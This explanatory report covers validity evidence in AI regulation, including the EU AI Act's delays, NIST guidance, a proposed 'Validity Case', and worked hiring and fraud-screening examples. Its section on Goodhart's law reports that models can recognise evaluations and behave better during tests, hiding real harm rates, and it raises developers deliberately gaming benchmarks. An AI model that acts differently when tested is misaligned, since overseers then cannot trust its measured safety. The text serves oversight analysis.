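Most of the other duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was the lack of *harmonised standards*, technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed two deadlines.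 By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. What regulators will accept as evidence under Article 10 is therefore still largely undecided.

The Omnibus also eases the problem of missing data on group membership. It lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

The most explicit American text is a voluntary playbook that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for its AI Risk Management Framework. Its entry MEASURE 2.5 warns about proxies that development teams construct for concepts like fairness, hireability and honesty, and advises teams to demonstrate that each proxy measures its concept. The entry calls this construct validity and cites Jacobs and Wallach. It also recommends checking external validity and internal validity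 (whether other factors explain the relationship).

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). An online notice says the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Construct validity isn't on that list, so the framework's advice on it may survive. In 2026 NIST sought comments on draft guidance for testing language models, but its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for supporting validity "are only beginning to emerge".

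Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, wrote its bidding terms with the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. The OECD's catalogue describes them as ethical requirements that public buyers place on companies selling services such as fraud detection. Universidad de los Andes, in Colombia, classes them as model contract clauses, which bind a supplier once they are part of a signed contract. Kaye explained to Hendrix that the agency decides which fairness metrics are appropriate, so the choice lies with the body that answers for the policy. But agency staff have to know enough to make that choice. For example, if a vendor reports equal selection rates but the agency is worried about wrongly refused benefits, staff will object only if they understand the difference.

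World Privacy Forum (2024) describes another Chilean project, an audit of a model that the agency SUSESO uses in resolving claims about work-related mental illness. The audit's criteria include bias and transparency. If the model learned from past rulings, testing its validity would also require checking whether those rulings correctly identified the illnesses that work caused.

### The Validity Case

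A rule also has to settle what happens when the evidence falls short. The Validity Case that Mukundan and colleagues propose would apply to any AI system that materially affects people's rights or opportunities. It sets out the evidence for each claim behind a decision, including claims that staff would pick up only from a screen or a manual. The institution answers seven questions:

1. **What claim will support the decision?** It names the property, the people, the setting, the period and the part the claim plays in the decision.
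2. **Do the observations support that meaning?** It explains how the labels came about and whose outcomes are missing.
3. **What could undermine the inference?** It examines rival explanations and facts that the data leave out.
4. **Why does the evidence apply here?** It compares the people and working conditions in the tests with those in actual use.
5. **What reliance is justified?** It weighs benefits, harms and alternatives, and sets limits on use.
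6. **Who must answer a challenge?** It names the people responsible and gives those affected a reviewer who can correct the decision.
7. **When must reliance change?** It lists the events that require a new validation and names someone who can suspend the system.

Asking what a metric means can overturn an apparently good result. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students given a general-purpose GPT-4 interface did better in practice, but worse than the control group once they lost access. Anyone who took the practice results as a measure of learning would have concluded that the software helped.

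Omitted facts can change what a number means even if the forecasts remain good. Suppose a student's university performance *Y* depends on an entrance-test score *X*₁ and the quality of their schooling *X*₂:

*Y* = *α* + *β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + *ε*

Here *α* is a constant, *ε* is random error, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the weights of the test score and of schooling. An analyst who leaves out schooling will estimate a weight *b*₁ for the test score that is off by

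*b*₁ − *β*₁ = *β*₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁)

Suppose, for illustration, that *β*₁ is 0.3, *β*₂ is 0.4, and the test score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with schooling. The analyst's estimate will be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, two-fifths of which comes from schooling. The university can still use the test to forecast grades. But if it treats a low score from a badly taught pupil as a sign of limited ability to learn, it adds to the disadvantage that lowered the score.

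The supplier provides evidence of what the system can do, and the institution using the system has to justify using it in its own setting. A designated assessor then reaches one of four findings for each claim.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Gather evidence, narrow the use or wait |
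| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions |

Mukundan and colleagues set no general pass mark for accuracy. They also reject averaging the answers into one score, because strong evidence on one question could hide a serious weakness on another. Where feasible, the standard of evidence should be fixed before testing so nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

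### A forecast mistaken for a character trait

In their hiring example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts they will leave within a year. The model's predictions were accurate for past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The plan depends on three claims: that the model can forecast how long applicants will stay, that a low score shows a lack of diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

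The diligence claim is the weakest. In a hypothetical warehouse with 100 day workers and 100 night workers, half of each shift is diligent. Over a year, 80% of the day workers stay but only 50% of the night workers do, because night work is exhausting. Diligent workers are no more likely to stay than others on the same shift. A model that gives every day applicant an 80% chance of staying and every night applicant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. Yet low scorers are as likely to be diligent as high scorers, and an employer who rejects everyone below 60% would hire no one for the night shift.

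The assessor should therefore require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence, including from managers' guidance and the recorded reasons for rejections. The employer may not guess instead that the applicant is lazy, since Mukundan and colleagues insist that uncertainty is not evidence of a bad trait.

The forecast may be sound, but the employer has to define what it predicts. Someone the firm dismisses after six months hasn't left in the same sense as someone who resigns, and a person hired three months ago has no one-year result yet. The model's data also cover only people who got through the old recruitment process, so the data don't show how well the model works for the kinds of applicants that process rejected.

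Even a good forecast wouldn't show that automatic rejection improves recruitment. The firm might lose people who would have done excellent work for ten months, or fail to fill its posts. Mukundan and colleagues would not approve automatic rejection until there is better evidence, such as a controlled trial on new applicants or a comparison with a validated test of the job's tasks. Any approval would specify the jobs, the applicants, the outcome and the model's role in the decision.

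An applicant could also challenge the forecast, for instance by explaining a career break. The explanation may show that past employees are a poor comparison, even though it doesn't produce a new probability, and the employer must say whether it changes the result. The applicant doesn't have to prove that they are diligent. Mukundan and colleagues base this burden of proof on *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right connected to dignity and autonomy. They extend the judgment by applying it to conclusions that institutions draw about people.

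### Who chooses the metric?

An assessor can check whether a number measures "relevance" or "risk" as an agency defines it, but somebody has to choose the definition. Jacobs and Mulligan argue in The Regulatory Review that this choice is an act of governance. American agencies normally have to give reasons for their policies and often have to invite public comment. Jacobs and Mulligan want the same requirements to cover policy choices built into software, whether an agency builds or buys it.

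The clearest candidates for public input are decisions that turn a vague legal word such as "appropriate" into a fixed number, or that favour one kind of error over another. Suppose 80 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and an agency can choose between two cut-offs.

| | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | 60 | 40 |
| Higher cut-off | 40 | 10 |

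The higher cut-off spares 30 honest people an investigation and misses 20 more fraudulent claims. Statisticians can estimate these numbers, but the people who pay for the benefits and the people who claim them have as much right to an opinion on which cut-off is better. Agencies could ask them through formal comments, staged expert and public review, or design sessions.

Consultation has limits. Few people will comment on a technical notice, and those who do may not be typical. The people consulted may also be unable to stop a project. Amsterdam's advisory council opposed Smart Check from the start, but the city still ran a live pilot. And public agreement can't make a measurement valid. Medical costs would be a poor measure of need even if everyone consulted had approved of them.

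### Quality control for governance tools

The tools that people use to check AI systems need checking too. Kaye and Dixon suggest starting with ISO 9001, a widely used family of standards for quality management, and its cycle of four steps, Plan-Do-Check-Act. For a SHAP package that a bank uses to explain refused loans, the cycle could run as follows:

- **Plan:** State the purpose, which is to help applicants contest a refusal, and decide what result would count as failure.
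- **Do:** Compare the explanations with what happens when one fact about an applicant changes, and try to trick the software.
- **Check:** Ask outside experts whether the tests covered enough datasets and settings.
- **Act:** Publish the results in language that non-experts can understand, correct the tool or its instructions, and begin again.

Kaye and Dixon also want publishers of large catalogues to require thorough documentation before they list a tool, covering its purpose, intended users, instructions and version history, and giving people a way to complain. A conflict-of-interest notice would disclose who funded the tool, whose commercial products it promotes and, for some tools, who can change the code. Their proposed catalogue entry also has a field for whether the tool is valid and reliable for its policy goals, so the OECD's entry on SHAP, for example, would give readers more than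 popularity figures.

ISO 9001 defines quality as meeting requirements, which is a weakness when rules borrow from it. If the requirement is to calculate the four-fifths ratio correctly, a tool can meet it and still be useless for judging a loan model in another country. Kaye and Dixon's planning step guards against this by first assessing whether the tool suits its purpose. Every later step depends on that assessment being honest, so the developer shouldn't be the only one who makes it.

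### When the metric becomes a target

A valid metric may not stay valid. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the metric instead of the goal behind it. *Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The impact ratio is easy to manipulate in this way. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 men who apply and 35 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. The next year, its recruiters discourage 15 weakly qualified women from applying. The employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 85 women, so the ratio rises to 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold, even though the number of women hired hasn't changed.

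A simple model shows how the metric loses its value. Let a score be the sum of true quality, with a variance of 1, and everything else that affects the score, with a variance of *v*. If the two are unrelated, the score's correlation with quality is

1 / √(1 + *v*)

Before anyone has a reason to manipulate the score, *v* might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.89. If some companies then work hard to raise their scores by other means and others don't, *v* might rise to 3, and the correlation would drop to 0.50 even though the formula for the score hasn't changed. If every company inflated its score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but the rising average would look like progress.

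*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI is especially vulnerable to this. Its main comparison is with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. AI developers could deliberately do the same, and benchmark questions can also leak into training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks for GPT-4. A higher score may then reflect familiarity with the questions as much as ability.

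Unlike the subjects of a school test or an economic statistic, AI models can also adapt to a test without anyone telling them to. The essay reports direct evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them and work out what the evaluation is for. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, the measurement error can be large. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of certain requests in real use, but recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, evaluators will measure a rate of 2% (0.20 × 10%).

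Testing a finished model doesn't normally change it, so the essay goes too far in claiming that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. A test can affect a model's behavior only if developers train the model on the results or use the scores to choose between versions. Evaluators have some protection against this because they can keep questions secret and replace them.

The essay proposes mostly institutional remedies. Every major evaluation framework would have a *sunset clause*, so that it expires unless someone shows that it still works. Independent reviewers with different incentives would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rush of near-perfect scores or a benchmark that improves while real results don't. Regulators would use several metrics that constrain one another, so a company that manipulates one may do worse on the rest. This works only if regulators choose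 the metrics in advance, because a company that can pick from a dozen fairness metrics afterwards will usually find one that it passes.

Monitoring AI systems in real use is the most direct way to address their ability to recognize tests. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. But a March 2026 NIST report cited in the essay found that such monitoring lags well behind testing before release.

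### Cost, delay and paperwork

The obvious objection to requiring all this evidence is its cost. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, reports an estimate of €29,300 a year per system for complying with the AI Act, of which validity evidence would be only a part. That total comes to about 29 cents per application for a hiring product that screens 100,000 applications a year, but almost €59 for one that screens 500. Mukundan and colleagues allow a vendor to spread the cost by preparing shared evidence for all its customers, but each customer would still have to show that the evidence applies to its own applicants.

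In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed those demands. The EU conceded in the Omnibus that the burden had been heavier than expected, though it blamed late standards and slow preparations by national governments. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish, but it doesn't make a validity study cheaper. A lighter rule could require a full Validity Case only where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

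Delay can also harm people if the software is better than what it would replace. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, applications went back to caseworkers with biases of their own. Mukundan and colleagues argue that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, and that regulators can authorise a controlled trial before they let the software make decisions. For example, a hospital could let a model suggest patients for extra help while doctors continued to make the decisions, then compare the model's suggestions with the doctors' choices. A trial would delay use of the software, but by much less than waiting for certainty would.

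Evidence cannot settle some disagreements about metrics. ProPublica and Northpointe could each have written a good Validity Case for its own metric, and a regulator would still have had to choose between them. Mukundan and colleagues accept that setting standards of evidence involves value judgements. Writing a case at least requires each side to name the definition it is using, so the two sides can argue about which errors matter more instead of whose calculation is right. The rule must then specify who decides, and Jacobs and Mulligan's proposals for public input are most useful for that decision.

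The objection that validity paperwork will become a formality is the hardest to answer, because impact assessments and model documentation have already become formalities in some companies. Mukundan and colleagues concede that a completed template "provides no assurance" and that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases improve decisions. As safeguards, they propose assessors with enough expertise, independence and access to evidence, and people with the authority to suspend a system.

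Regulators could also test the assessors by submitting ten cases with serious planted flaws, such as a retention forecast presented as a measure of diligence. An assessor who catches such flaws at least half the time would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all ten (0.5^10), so one who approved them all would almost certainly not be reading them properly. The assessors must not be able to tell the planted cases from real ones, or Goodhart's law will apply to this test too.
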